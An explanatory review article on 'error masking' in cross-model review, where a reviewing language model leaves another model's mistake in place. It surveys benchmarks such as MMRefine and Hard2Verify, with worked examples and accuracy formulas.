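# Error masking when one language model corrects another model's solution

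## How a model reviewing another's solution can let an error through

Language models write proofs, programs and analyses faster than people can check them, so developers often ask a second model to check the first one's solution by judging or rewriting it. Error masking happens when the second model leaves an error in the solution, and anyone who receives it has reason to think it has been checked.

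A model reviewing another's solution can copy an error from it, even when it solves the same problem correctly alone. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) asked two models how many natural numbers below 1000 have exactly three distinct positive divisors. Such a number must be the square of a prime p, with divisors 1, p and p². The largest prime that qualifies is 31, since 31² is 961 and 37² is 1369. There are eleven primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B found the right method but looked for primes less than 31, so its list ended at 29 and it answered 10. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, included 31 when it worked alone and answered 11. When Zhang and Shrestha gave it the Llama solution to review, it wrote the correct bound, "less than or equal to 31", but copied the list that ends at 29 and answered 10.

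In this exchange, Llama-3.1-8B is the generator, the model that writes the initial solution. Qwen3-8B is the reviewer, the model that reads that solution and accepts, rejects or rewrites it. A model's solo answer is the one it gives when it has seen only the question, and Qwen3-8B's was 11. An observer needs the solo answer to tell this failure from a lack of ability. A reviewer that also gets 10 alone passes the draft because it makes the same mistake. Qwen3-8B could solve the problem alone but did not give the correct answer after reading the draft.

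Zhang and Shrestha picked this one question from a much larger experiment as an illustration, so it cannot show how often this happens. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, but newer and larger models also have trouble judging finished work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, accept or reject completed code without knowing who wrote it. The models were right 53% of the time.

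### Why a second model looked like the remedy

Cross-model refinement, in which one model reviews and corrects another's solution, owes much of its appeal to the poor record of self-review, in which a model checks its own work. Several early papers had reported large gains from self-review. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of those gains to the use of answer keys. The experimenters stopped the revision as soon as the model was right, so it could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Without it, two rounds of self-review lowered GPT-3.5 to 74.7% and GPT-4 from 95.5% to 89.0%, a loss of 13 questions in a sample of 200. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was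 correct. A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, attributed the weakness to the feedback. Outside a few tasks where checking is unusually easy, they found no study in which a model improved its answers using feedback it generated through prompting alone, but models revised well when they received reliable feedback from elsewhere. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, cites similar work by Tyen and colleagues, who found that models struggle to find a logical mistake but can usually correct it once someone tells them where it is. If finding the mistake is the hard part, it makes sense to try a reviewer with different training and habits. Zhang and Shrestha call this a "natural choice", and Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, notes that AI coding assistants already include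 tools for cross-model review. However, there was little evidence to support the step. According to Kamoi and colleagues, research on cross-model correction had mostly used small, specially trained models to correct large ones, or had set models of similar ability to debate each other.

### A verdict or a rewrite

Researchers ask for a review in two formats, and the format determines how directly they can observe masking.

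In the first kind of review, the reviewer returns a verdict. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models a specification and a hardware module written in Verilog, and asked them to judge whether the module was correct or buggy without repairing it. Simulation had already shown which modules were buggy, so a masked error is a buggy module that the reviewer called correct. Eleven of the 12 models made this mistake on at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. This rate is far lower than in Cuadron and Gupta's coding result, but some of the models achieved it by rejecting many correct modules too, and the harshest rejected 59% of them. A low masking rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same reviewer rejects correct work.

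A verdict also doesn't show whether the reviewer saw the actual error. Mahmud had other models audit the reasons behind the rejections, and a human checked every reason they marked as false. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained the defect in only 41%. It rejected the rest for a false or vague reason and missed the real defect. Those rejections were correct, but the reasons didn't help whoever has to fix the module, which matters wherever a rejection leads to a revision. In Tanveer's experiment, for example, the reviewer attaches a written critique to each rejection and the generator gets one attempt to revise.

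In the second format, the reviewer writes a full solution of its own, as in the prime-counting case. Qwen3-8B was told that the proposed solution might be correct or incorrect, and that it should keep a correct solution, fix any error, and return a complete solution either way. The reviewer doesn't have to state whether it accepted the draft, so observers usually have to infer this from the final answer. If the generator's wrong answer comes back unchanged, they count the error as masked.

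In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) study debates between models and self-review, and count a detection whenever the answer changes. They acknowledge that a changed answer may reflect a fresh calculation, random variation or a difference in formatting instead of a noticed mistake. This rule therefore credits a reviewer with detecting an error if it ignores the draft, solves the problem afresh and reaches a different wrong answer, even though it may never have looked for an error. In 30 cases that they checked by hand, the rule agreed with the annotator 73.3% of the time at first, and 93.3% after they resolved cases in which the software had misread an answer.

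The rule can also err in the other direction. Qwen3-8B replaced "less than 31" in the Llama solution with the correct bound but didn't carry the change into the list. Because the answer was 10 both before and after the review, a comparison of answers counts this as a masked error, even though the text contains half a correction. The distinction doesn't matter to a user who takes only the final answer, but it does to a researcher who wants to know whether reviewers fail to detect mistakes or detect them and fail to finish correcting them.

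### What can happen to a solution

A reviewer given a wrong solution can mask the error, repair the solution, or reject it for a replacement that is also wrong (a miscorrection). A correct solution either stays correct or breaks, meaning a wrong answer replaces it.

A false rejection, in which the reviewer declares a correct solution wrong, does not always break the solution. If the generator does the revising, it can return its original answer despite the bad critique, and then the false rejection does no harm. It can also return a wrong answer unchanged after a good critique. Tanveer puts these unchanged revisions in a separate category. If those with a wrong original answer had to go in another category, they would belong with the miscorrections, because the reviewer caught the error and the failure came afterwards.

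"Error masking" is a descriptive label, and papers use other names for it or for something close to it. Mahmud calls it false acceptance or a missed bug. Nilayam and colleagues call it "inherit-propagate", meaning that the second stage inherits the error and passes it on. Paik, Kim and Im (2025) call it refinement failure in *MMRefine*, a benchmark of mathematics problems with and without images. They also divide repair into steps, which distinguishes a reviewer that detects the first error without correcting it from one that corrects it and then makes a mistake later.

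These names rest on different evidence, so their rates are hard to compare. Mahmud counts verdicts, and Nilayam and colleagues compare answers. Paik and colleagues use another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the review identified the error, and its judgments agreed with those of human judges 72% of the time. A review that points out the mistake but still ends on the generator's wrong number counts as detection under their definition, but would count as masking in a comparison of answers.

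### What final accuracy conceals

Many studies report only how accurate the answers are before and after review. Four quantities connect the two figures. Let a be the generator's accuracy, f the share of its correct answers that the review breaks, m the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer masks, and r the share of detected errors that end in a correct answer. Then

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − m)r

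The first term is the share of answers that are correct and stay correct after review. The second multiplies the share of answers that are wrong, 1 − a, by the fraction of those that the reviewer catches, 1 − m, and by the fraction of the caught answers that are then repaired, r.

Suppose that the generator is right 60% of the time, the reviewer breaks 5% of the correct answers and masks 30% of the wrong ones, and half of the detected errors are repaired. These values are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

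| Outcome | Share of all solutions | With a = 0.60, f = 0.05, m = 0.30, r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and kept | a(1 − f) | 0.57 |
| Correct, then broken | af | 0.03 |
| Wrong and masked | (1 − a)m | 0.12 |
| Wrong and miscorrected | (1 − a)(1 − m)(1 − r) | 0.14 |
| Wrong and repaired | (1 − a)(1 − m)r | 0.14 |

Accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The remaining 0.29 consists of 0.12 masked, 0.14 miscorrected and 0.03 broken.

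We can infer almost nothing about m from the figure of 0.71, because m and r enter the formula only through the product (1 − m)r, which is 0.35 in this example. A reviewer that masks no errors and repairs 35% of them produces the same 0.71 as one that masks 60% and repairs 87.5% of the rest. With the second reviewer, however, 24 of every hundred solutions are wrong and pass through review unchanged. This difference matters to the user because the two models agree after a masked error, while a miscorrection leaves a record of disagreement that a cautious user can treat as a reason to look again.

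Review can raise accuracy even when the masking rate is high. It does so whenever it repairs more answers than it breaks, that is, whenever (1 − a)(1 − m)r is greater than af. With the other values as above, this holds for any m below 0.85, so a reviewer could accept five out of six wrong answers and still improve average accuracy. The limit is higher for a weaker generator, about 0.96 if the generator is right only 30% of the time, because there are more wrong answers to repair and fewer correct ones to break.

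In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a shorter version of the formula for self-review. They write accuracy after revision as a weighted sum of two rates: the share of correct answers that stay correct, 1 − f, and the share of wrong answers that become correct, (1 − m)r. The second rate doesn't separate missed errors from failed repairs. When Qwen2.5-72B-Chat reviewed its own GSM8K answers, its accuracy rose from 95.7% to 95.9%, but only 7.5% of its wrong answers became right. The other 92.5% stayed wrong, and the two rates don't show whether the model overlooked those errors or changed the answers and failed again. From these rates alone, m could be anywhere from 0 to 0.925.

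Yang and colleagues also found a trade-off between the two rates. When they prompted Llama3-8B-Instruct to look for errors, the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, averaged over three datasets, but the share of correct answers it kept fell from 90.9% to 67.8%. A prompt that encouraged confidence had the opposite effect on both. Making a reviewer more suspicious to reduce masking is therefore likely to make it change more correct answers to wrong ones, at least when prompting is the only tool.

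Errors can also stay hidden when a different model reviews the solution. In Tanveer's experiment, a reviewer from another model family raised accuracy on 100 olympiad problems from 52% to 64% without making any correct answers wrong, but it caught only 56% of the generator's 48 wrong solutions and let 21 through. Those 21 include any solutions whose reviews were unreadable, which Tanveer counted as accepted.

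## Benchmarks built on solutions from several models

Tanveer's reviewer read solutions from only one generator, so the 21 wrong solutions it let through could be due to a weak reviewer, a generator whose mistakes are hard to see, or a poor match between the two. A researcher can begin to separate these explanations by collecting solutions from several models and giving the same collection to every reviewer. Paik and colleagues built MMRefine this way and broke down some of its results by generator.

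### How MMRefine scores a review

The benchmark starts from 200 mathematics problems, half in text alone and half with a picture. Four models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much smaller Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, wrote 800 solutions to them. Paik and colleagues left these solutions unchanged, so the errors are ones that models really make, unlike the errors that some earlier benchmarks planted in correct solutions. The paper's percentages are consistent with 533 wrong solutions and 267 correct ones.

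Seventeen models then reviewed the solutions. Each model read a problem and a solution, with instructions to check the steps in order, stop at the first error, explain it, and rewrite the solution from that point. Each review ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect and a final answer.

A review has six possible outcomes. If the solution is correct, the reviewer can confirm it or falsely reject it. If the solution is wrong, the reviewer can miss the first error, find it (a detection), find it and fix that step (a correction), or also get everything after that step right (a full repair). Every full repair therefore also counts as a correction and a detection.

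To provide a standard for judging the reviews, Paik and colleagues had OpenAI's reasoning model o1 write reference feedback on the wrong solutions, working from human-written answers. They tested this feedback by giving it to GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. If any of the three models could not then fix the solution, the researchers regenerated the feedback or corrected it by hand. GPT-4o also acted as the judge, comparing each review with the reference feedback and marking whether the review had detected the error, corrected it and reached a sound solution.

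A correction can reach the right final answer without fully repairing the solution. One problem asks how much paint covers a cube with pieces cut out of it, given that the whole cube takes 9 litres. Claude's solution left out the surfaces inside the cuts and arrived at 8 litres. Gemini noticed the omission but miscounted the inner surfaces, got 8.67 litres, and rounded to 9, which happens to be correct. Paik and colleagues recorded the error as detected but not corrected, whereas comparing only the final answers would have counted it as a repair.

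They summarise each reviewer in one number, measured in percentage points:

RefScore = full repairs (% of wrong solutions) − false rejections (% of correct solutions)

The scale runs from −100 to 100. A reviewer that approves everything scores 0 because it repairs nothing and rejects nothing, even though it masks every error.

### The reviewer that missed the fewest errors

All the reviewers are models from 2024 or thereabouts, so the rates below describe an older generation of systems.

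| Reviewer | Missed errors | Full repairs | False rejections | RefScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.57% | 29.27% | 6.74% | 22.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.75% | 45.22% | 22.10% | 23.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.95% | 18.95% | 6.74% | 12.21 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 15.57% | 20.26% | 17.98% | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 22.14% | 10.51% | 32.96% | −22.45 |

Gemini accepted only about 20 of the 533 wrong solutions, compared with 83 for GPT-4o and 149 for Claude. It also rejected 59 of the 267 correct solutions, while GPT-4o and Claude each rejected 18. Gemini still comes out ahead on this collection because it fully repaired 241 solutions, compared with 156 for GPT-4o. But two-thirds of the solutions in the collection are wrong, which favors a model that rejects solutions readily, since it has more wrong solutions to repair than correct ones to damage.

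The order changes with a better generator. Suppose that both reviewers keep the same rates and that every false rejection turns a correct answer into a wrong one, which somewhat overstates the harm. Gemini is the better choice only when the generator is right less than about 51% of the time. If the generator is right 90% of the time, then in every thousand solutions Gemini repairs 45 and wrongly rejects 199, while GPT-4o repairs 29 and wrongly rejects 61. Both would do more harm than good, and Gemini would do much more harm than GPT-4o.

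Gemini did poorly mostly on the visual problems, where its RefScore was −8.8. On the text problems it scored 45.1, the highest of the four models that also wrote solutions. GPT-4o scored 12.9 on the visual problems and 33.8 on the text problems.

Paik and colleagues also tried sampling four reviews of each solution and using a second model, trained to score reasoning steps, to choose among them. For all four models they tested, false rejections fell and missed errors rose. GPT-4o's false rejections halved to 3.37%, while its missed errors rose from 15.57% to 20.83%. Yang and colleagues had found the same trade-off when they used prompts to make a model more or less confident in its own answers.

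In one masked error from the benchmark, Claude reviewed GPT-4o's solution step by step and still accepted its wrong answer. The problem shows a tower of light and dark blocks from the side and from above, and asks how many blocks are light. Blocks rest only on blocks of their own colour, and the correct answer is 20. GPT-4o assumed that the colours alternate within each layer and gave the five layers 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 light blocks, for a total of 15. Claude marked every step correct, including the count, called the solution "methodical and accurate", and returned 15.

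The addition is right, and the layers do follow the pattern GPT-4o assumed, so checking the solution for internal consistency doesn't reveal the error. Only a fresh count from the picture would reveal it, and Claude's review doesn't include one. Instructing a model to review step by step doesn't guarantee that it will do a fresh count.

### How far to trust the judge

As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with human judges 72% of the time and with o1 73% of the time, which limits how far these rates can be trusted. The false rejection rates are fairly reliable because they come directly from the reviewer's written verdict, but the rates of missed errors and repairs are not. A judge that disagrees with people in more than a quarter of cases can only roughly measure the 12-point difference between GPT-4o's missed errors and Claude's. If it errs about equally often on every reviewer's work, the ranking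 is probably right, though the rates may be far off. GPT-4o also judged its own reviews, so it could miss the same mistake both as reviewer and as judge.

The results for the smallest reviewer suggest that the judge, GPT-4o, was too lenient. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B rejected 75.66% of the correct solutions, so it seems to have objected to most of what it read. GPT-4o still credited it with detecting the error in 63.60% of the wrong solutions, of which it corrected 2.06%. Some of those detections were probably objections that were close to the actual mistake by chance. If GPT-4o was as lenient with the larger reviewers, their true masking rates are higher than the table shows.

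### Results by generator

For the four models that both wrote and reviewed solutions, Paik and colleagues calculated a separate RefScore for each generator's work.

| Reviewer | Llama's solutions | Claude's solutions | Gemini's solutions | GPT-4o's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.41 | 16.90 | 14.82 | 20.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.06 | 21.79 | 11.86 | 18.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.49 | 3.69 | 7.06 | 19.65 |
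| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −19.50 | −30.01 | −24.51 | −15.83 |

Each row shows one reviewer's scores on solutions from the four generators. Gemini scored highest on Llama's solutions, at 38.06, and scored 11.86 on its own. GPT-4o also scored highest on Llama's solutions, but its second-highest score was on its own. Claude scored 18.49 on Llama's solutions, slightly higher on GPT-4o's, and 3.69 on its own.

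By this comparison, Gemini and Claude look poor at reviewing their own solutions, though part of Gemini's low score on its own work comes from solutions that are hard for any reviewer to improve. GPT-4o also got its lowest score on Gemini's solutions, and Claude its second lowest. Claude was a weaker reviewer than GPT-4o or Gemini on three of the four sets of solutions, including its own.

After allowing for row and column averages, all four models still score about three to six points lower on their own work than expected. Each generator contributed only about 200 solutions, so chance could produce a gap of that size in any one cell, but all four models show a gap in the same direction. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs with human grades, offers some support, since every model tested except Qwen3-235B-A22B judged its own proofs less accurately than other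 models' proofs.

Paik and colleagues suggest that Llama's solutions produce such high scores because Llama's errors fall on easier problems. Their measure of difficulty makes this partly true by definition. They call a problem easy if three of the four models solved it, so GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude must all have solved any easy problem that Llama failed. A problem that Gemini failed can count as easy only if Llama solved it, which can't happen often if Llama is the weakest of the four. The measure will therefore show a weak model failing on easy problems whatever its mistakes look like.

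Their explanation may still be right, but the measure shows only that the strong reviewers could often solve the problems on which Llama failed. It does not show whether Llama's mistakes were also easier to see. A fairer test would hold difficulty constant by comparing wrong solutions by Llama and Gemini to the same problem.

RefScore by generator also doesn't isolate missed errors. A higher score can come from catching more errors, repairing more of those caught, or rejecting fewer correct solutions. Gemini missed only about 20 errors across all four generators, so most of the 26-point gap between its scores on Llama's solutions and its own probably comes from repairs and false rejections. *RealCritic* (2025) found that critique of another model's solutions generally repaired more wrong answers than self-critique, but also carried a higher risk of spoiling correct ones. A score that subtracts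 spoiled answers from repaired ones can hide both changes.

### Missed errors by generator, with human labels

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a newer benchmark that avoids both the judge and the combined score. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They failed a step if it contained a mistake, followed from an earlier mistake, or relied on a result without adequate support. Reviewers then marked every step correct or incorrect.

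As reviewers, all three models caught errors most easily in Claude's solutions and least easily in Gemini's. This holds when only error detection is counted, leaving out repairs and false rejections. Claude was the weakest solver of the three, with 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72, so the result resembles the Llama column in MMRefine. Problem difficulty may again contribute, because a strong model's mistakes are concentrated on the hardest problems. The strict marking may also contribute, because every step that depends on an early mistake is marked wrong, so one mistake can give the reviewer many chances to catch an error.

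Gemini was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions and did better on its own, so self-review was not always harder. Both models were more likely to accept correct steps from their own solutions than from other models'. Gemini accepted 92.86% of its own correct steps, compared with a low of 85.09% for GPT-5's.

The benchmark also shows roughly how often a reviewer accepts a flawed solution as a whole. Pandit and colleagues report the arithmetic and harmonic means of two rates, the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected. These means determine both rates. For Claude Sonnet 4, the means are 78.24 and 73.44, which give rates of about 98% and 59%. Since Claude marked nearly everything as correct, the lower figure must be its rejection rate, so it accepted about 41% of flawed solutions.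 The same calculation gives about 84% for Llama-3.3-70B and at most 14% for GPT-5. A flawed solution counts as rejected if the reviewer marks any step as wrong, even if the error is in a different step.

Models from 2026 still accept many flawed proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) contains 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, each with an expert verdict. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs, but also 62.1% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 on its highest reasoning setting accepted only 26.7% of the invalid proofs, but rejected 21.1% of the valid ones. These rates shouldn't be taken as typical of proof review, because the benchmark deliberately kept proofs on which another model's repeated checks had disagreed. The paper also doesn't break the results down by which model wrote the proof. Still, the results show the same tradeoff between missed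 errors and false rejections that separated Claude and Gemini in 2024, though with different models on each side.

Kong and colleagues reduced missed errors in their own reviewer by running it eight times and accepting a proof only if all eight runs approved. The share of invalid proofs rejected rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. Pandit and colleagues had run gpt-oss-20B repeatedly and taken a majority vote, with almost no gain. The voting rule may explain some of the difference. If most runs miss the same subtle mistake, a majority vote will miss it too, but a rule requiring unanimous approval will catch it if even one run does.

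### Solving the problem and finding the mistake

If strong reviewers do well on Llama's solutions because they can solve the problems themselves, then models that are better at solving problems should also be better at finding errors. Results across models partly support this. On 31 doctoral-level problems, Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 models wrote proofs with how well they reviewed other proofs of the same statements. The rank correlation between writing valid proofs and rejecting invalid ones for sound reasons was 0.78. It fell to 0.21 with a balanced score that also counted accepting valid proofs, partly because GPT-5.5, the best prover, was such a strict reviewer.

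A model can also overlook mistakes in others' work that it rarely makes itself. GPT-5.5 made structural errors, such as leaving an argument incomplete, in only 2 of its 94 failed proofs, but as a reviewer it passed 25 proofs with such errors.

For a given model, success at solving a problem is a poor predictor of whether it will find the mistake in a wrong solution to that problem. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models wrong solutions to grade-school word problems and to problems from a harder set, PRM800K, and asked them to find the first wrong step. In one condition the model saw only the problem and the wrong solution, and in another it also saw a correct worked solution.

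| Model | Word problems: alone | Word problems: with correct solution | PRM800K: alone | PRM800K: with correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.90% | 62.38% | 24.12% | 39.54% |
| GPT-4o | 54.49% | 63.57% | 39.29% | 43.72% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.89% | 64.07% | 42.51% | 49.69% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.01% | 30.44% | 21.86% | 28.50% |

Even when given the correct solution, the best model found the incorrect step in only about 64% of the word problems and half of the harder ones. Random guessing would have been right 18% and 10% of the time. One obstacle is that two solutions to the same problem often use different methods, so their steps don't line up. Most models did better when they first corrected the wrong solution while keeping its method, then compared the two versions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.40% on the harder problems.

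Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned to solve mathematics problems, did worse on the word problems when it was given the correct solution, and even worse, at 19.10%, when it had to write the corrected version first. Srivatsa and colleagues found that it often left the original mistake in place and added false steps later so that the solution still reached the right answer. In one such case, it could do the step it had left wrong correctly when it solved the problem alone. Qwen3-8B had similarly copied a mistake with the prime numbers, but that mistake carried through to the answer.

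Every solution in this experiment was wrong and the models only had to say where, so failing to find the step is different from error masking. A reviewer with the correct solution could reject most wrong ones just by comparing final answers, but this experiment, like Mahmud's audit of the reasons for rejection, measures whether the reviewer knows what went wrong. Feedback that names the error seems to help more than a worked answer does. In *RefineBench*, a set of 1,000 problems in 11 fields, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 points when it revised without guidance, but commercial models and large open ones brought their answers close to perfect within five rounds of targeted feedback.

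Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak correlation, below 0.2, between solving a problem and locating the error in a solution to it. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.78 that Kong and colleagues report, which compares models with one another. Models that are better at math tend to be better reviewers overall, but a model's success on a given problem only weakly predicts whether it will find the mistake in a solution to that problem. The models Srivatsa and colleagues tested are also about two years older.

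### A reviewer with training in revision

Most models learn to solve problems and only incidentally to check solutions. In *ThinkTwice*, Jiao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B, to do both. The training alternated between solving a set of problems and revising the model's own solutions to them. The model was rewarded whenever its final answer was right, and the instruction to revise did not indicate whether the first attempt was right.

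They then had differently trained versions of these models revise one another's solutions to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. The versions included one trained in revision, the untrained models, and some whose training had rewarded only solving. The version trained in revision achieved the highest accuracy after review, whichever version had written the solution.

The generators in this experiment were close relatives of the reviewer, so the result doesn't show how the training works on solutions from an unrelated model. The score also counts a success if any one of four revisions reaches the right answer, so a reviewer could keep the generator's mistake in the other three and still get full credit. Nor can the score separate missed errors from failed repairs. Some of the advantage may also come from better problem solving rather than better reviewing. With four attempts each, the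 Qwen3-4B version trained in revision solved 65.57% of problems alone, compared with 62.22% for a version trained by the standard method. It could have ignored some of the drafts and solved those problems from scratch.

The training records are more encouraging about the tradeoff between missed errors and false rejections. Throughout training, the version that practised revision corrected more of its wrong solutions than the standard version did. In the second half of training, it made almost none of its correct solutions wrong, while the standard version did this at more than five times the rate. Prompts and selection among reviews had reduced one kind of failure but increased the other, whereas training on revision reduced both. However, these rates come from the model revising its own solutions to problems in its training set, and they may not carry over to another model's work.

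## Experiments that pair many generators with many reviewers

MMRefine's scores by generator come from a crossed design, in which every reviewer judges solutions from every generator. The results form a grid with a row for each reviewer and a column for each generator. A lenient reviewer accepts many wrong solutions across its row, and acceptance is high down the column of a generator whose mistakes are hard to see. Any variation that the row and column averages don't explain is specific to the pair, such as a model reviewing its own work.

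Each cell of the grid holds two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that the reviewer accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. The masking rate, m in the earlier formula, is 1 − TNR. Because "positive" means acceptance, a "false positive rate" in this literature is a masking rate.

### Fifteen models in both roles

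In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models write solutions and review one another's. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The tasks were 2,347 mathematics problems (from grade-school word problems to olympiad questions), 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 problems in logic, reading and graduate science. Each model attempted every problem 64 times. A reviewer received the problem and one solution, wrote out its reasoning, then judged the solution correct or incorrect.

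Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. As problems became easier, TPR rose steadily, but TNR showed no clear trend. A plausible explanation for the rise in TPR is that reviewers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on a hard problem they may reject a correct solution because their own is wrong. In one problem about swapping coloured balls between two bags, GPT-4o calculated a probability of 1/5 and rejected the correct answer, 1/3. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake in its own working.

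The generators in MMRefine had failed on different problems. Zhou and colleagues avoided this difference by calculating TNR only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once in its 64 attempts. For each problem, they drew one wrong solution per generator, repeated the draw eight times, and averaged the results. Every column of the grid therefore covers the same problems with the same weights.

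TNR still fell steeply as generators got stronger. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's, so its masking rate rose from 32% to 83%. The pattern held in all three domains and for nearly every reviewer. TPR was mostly above 70% and approached 100% for the strongest generators. Reviewers therefore accepted more of the strong generators' solutions, both right and wrong, but the increase was much larger for wrong ones.

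The decline also appeared with a 235-billion-parameter reviewer, and with a prompt that made the reviewer solve the problem before judging. It was apparently milder in two models that reason at length before giving a verdict. All of these models are at least a year old, and none is close to the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Why a strong generator's mistakes pass

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-72B reviews two wrong solutions to the same problem. Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the two primes have an even sum. The sum is even if both pick 2 (1 chance in 36) or both pick an odd prime (25 in 36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

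Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly and noted that a 2 with an odd prime gives an odd sum, but it then added the probability of that case to the total and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B pointed out the contradiction and calculated 13/18. GPT-4o made its mistake earlier, when it stated that both numbers must be odd for the sum to be even. This omitted the case where both players pick 2, but the rest of the solution followed correctly from the statement and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false statement in its review and accepted the answer, although it had calculated the correct answer when it reviewed Llama's solution.

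Zhou and colleagues conclude from such cases that weak generators make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. They say strong generators carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument, so a reviewer that checks each step against the one before finds nothing wrong. The tower of blocks problem in MMRefine, where Claude approved GPT-4o's count, fits this description.

To test the explanation, they had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for three kinds of surface error: self-contradiction, a basic slip in arithmetic or fact, and a missing final answer. Wrong solutions from stronger generators contained such errors less often, as the explanation predicts.

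This evidence is indirect because it is a correlation across 15 generators, and stronger models' solutions also differ in other ways. For example, their wrong answers may be more plausible. In the prime-number case, Llama's answer of 100% is obviously absurd, while 25/36 is very close to the correct answer. A more direct test would be to check whether reviewers reject a single generator's wrong solutions more often when they contain surface errors. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is also a language model, so if fluent writing hides contradictions from reviewers, it may hide them from the judge too. Part of the measured fall in surface errors could then be due to the judge missing more of them.

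### The error depth hypothesis

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, proposes a similar idea, the "error depth hypothesis", for models that correct their own work. On this hypothesis, weaker models make more arithmetic slips, which a second look can fix, while stronger models make fewer errors but deeper ones, in how they set up the problem or reason about it, that are harder to correct.

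Li tested three older models on 500 of the more complex word problems in GSM8K and asked each to check its own wrong solutions.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong solutions | Errors detected | Errors corrected in one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |

DeepSeek, the strongest model, corrected the smallest share of its errors, but that share is based on only 5 corrections out of 30 errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. The gap is clearer after up to three rounds of checking and solving again, when GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors, Claude 61% and DeepSeek 20%. However, a model that solves two-thirds of these problems will often get one right on another try, even if its original mistake wasn't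 shallow.

The detection rates don't support a simple link between strength and masking. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 were about equally accurate, but Claude missed 90% of its own errors and GPT-3.5 missed 18%, with DeepSeek in between. The direct evidence on error depth is also weak, because each model classified its own errors, and a model that misunderstood a problem may not recognize that it did. GPT-3.5 labelled 62% of its errors as calculation mistakes, compared with 22% for DeepSeek. Li also didn't compare the models' errors on the same set of problems, so DeepSeek's 30 failures may come from harder problems than the other models' failures.

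### When the answer key is wrong

Li counts a solution as wrong if it disagrees with the benchmark's answer, as do Zhou and colleagues, but benchmark answers contain mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that label errors are pervasive in popular benchmarks, and revised examples from 15 of them to measure reliability properly. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of the error cases they audited to flaws in the benchmarks.

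Mistakes in the answer key would make strong generators' errors look harder to detect than they are. If the key is wrong, a strong model's correct solution counts as an error, and a reviewer that rightly accepts it appears to have missed that error. Zhou and colleagues' filter doesn't remove problems with wrong keys, because it keeps problems that every generator got "wrong" at least once, and those with wrong keys nearly always meet that condition.

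The gap is probably too large for wrong answer keys to explain fully. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepted all correct work and rejected 68% of Qwen3-32B's real mistakes, the same rate as for Llama-3.1-8B's. To produce the measured rate of 17%, three-quarters of the Qwen3-32B answers marked wrong would have to be correct. That share seems too high for a model of its strength on mostly well-used mathematics sets, but a smaller share could still explain some of the gap.

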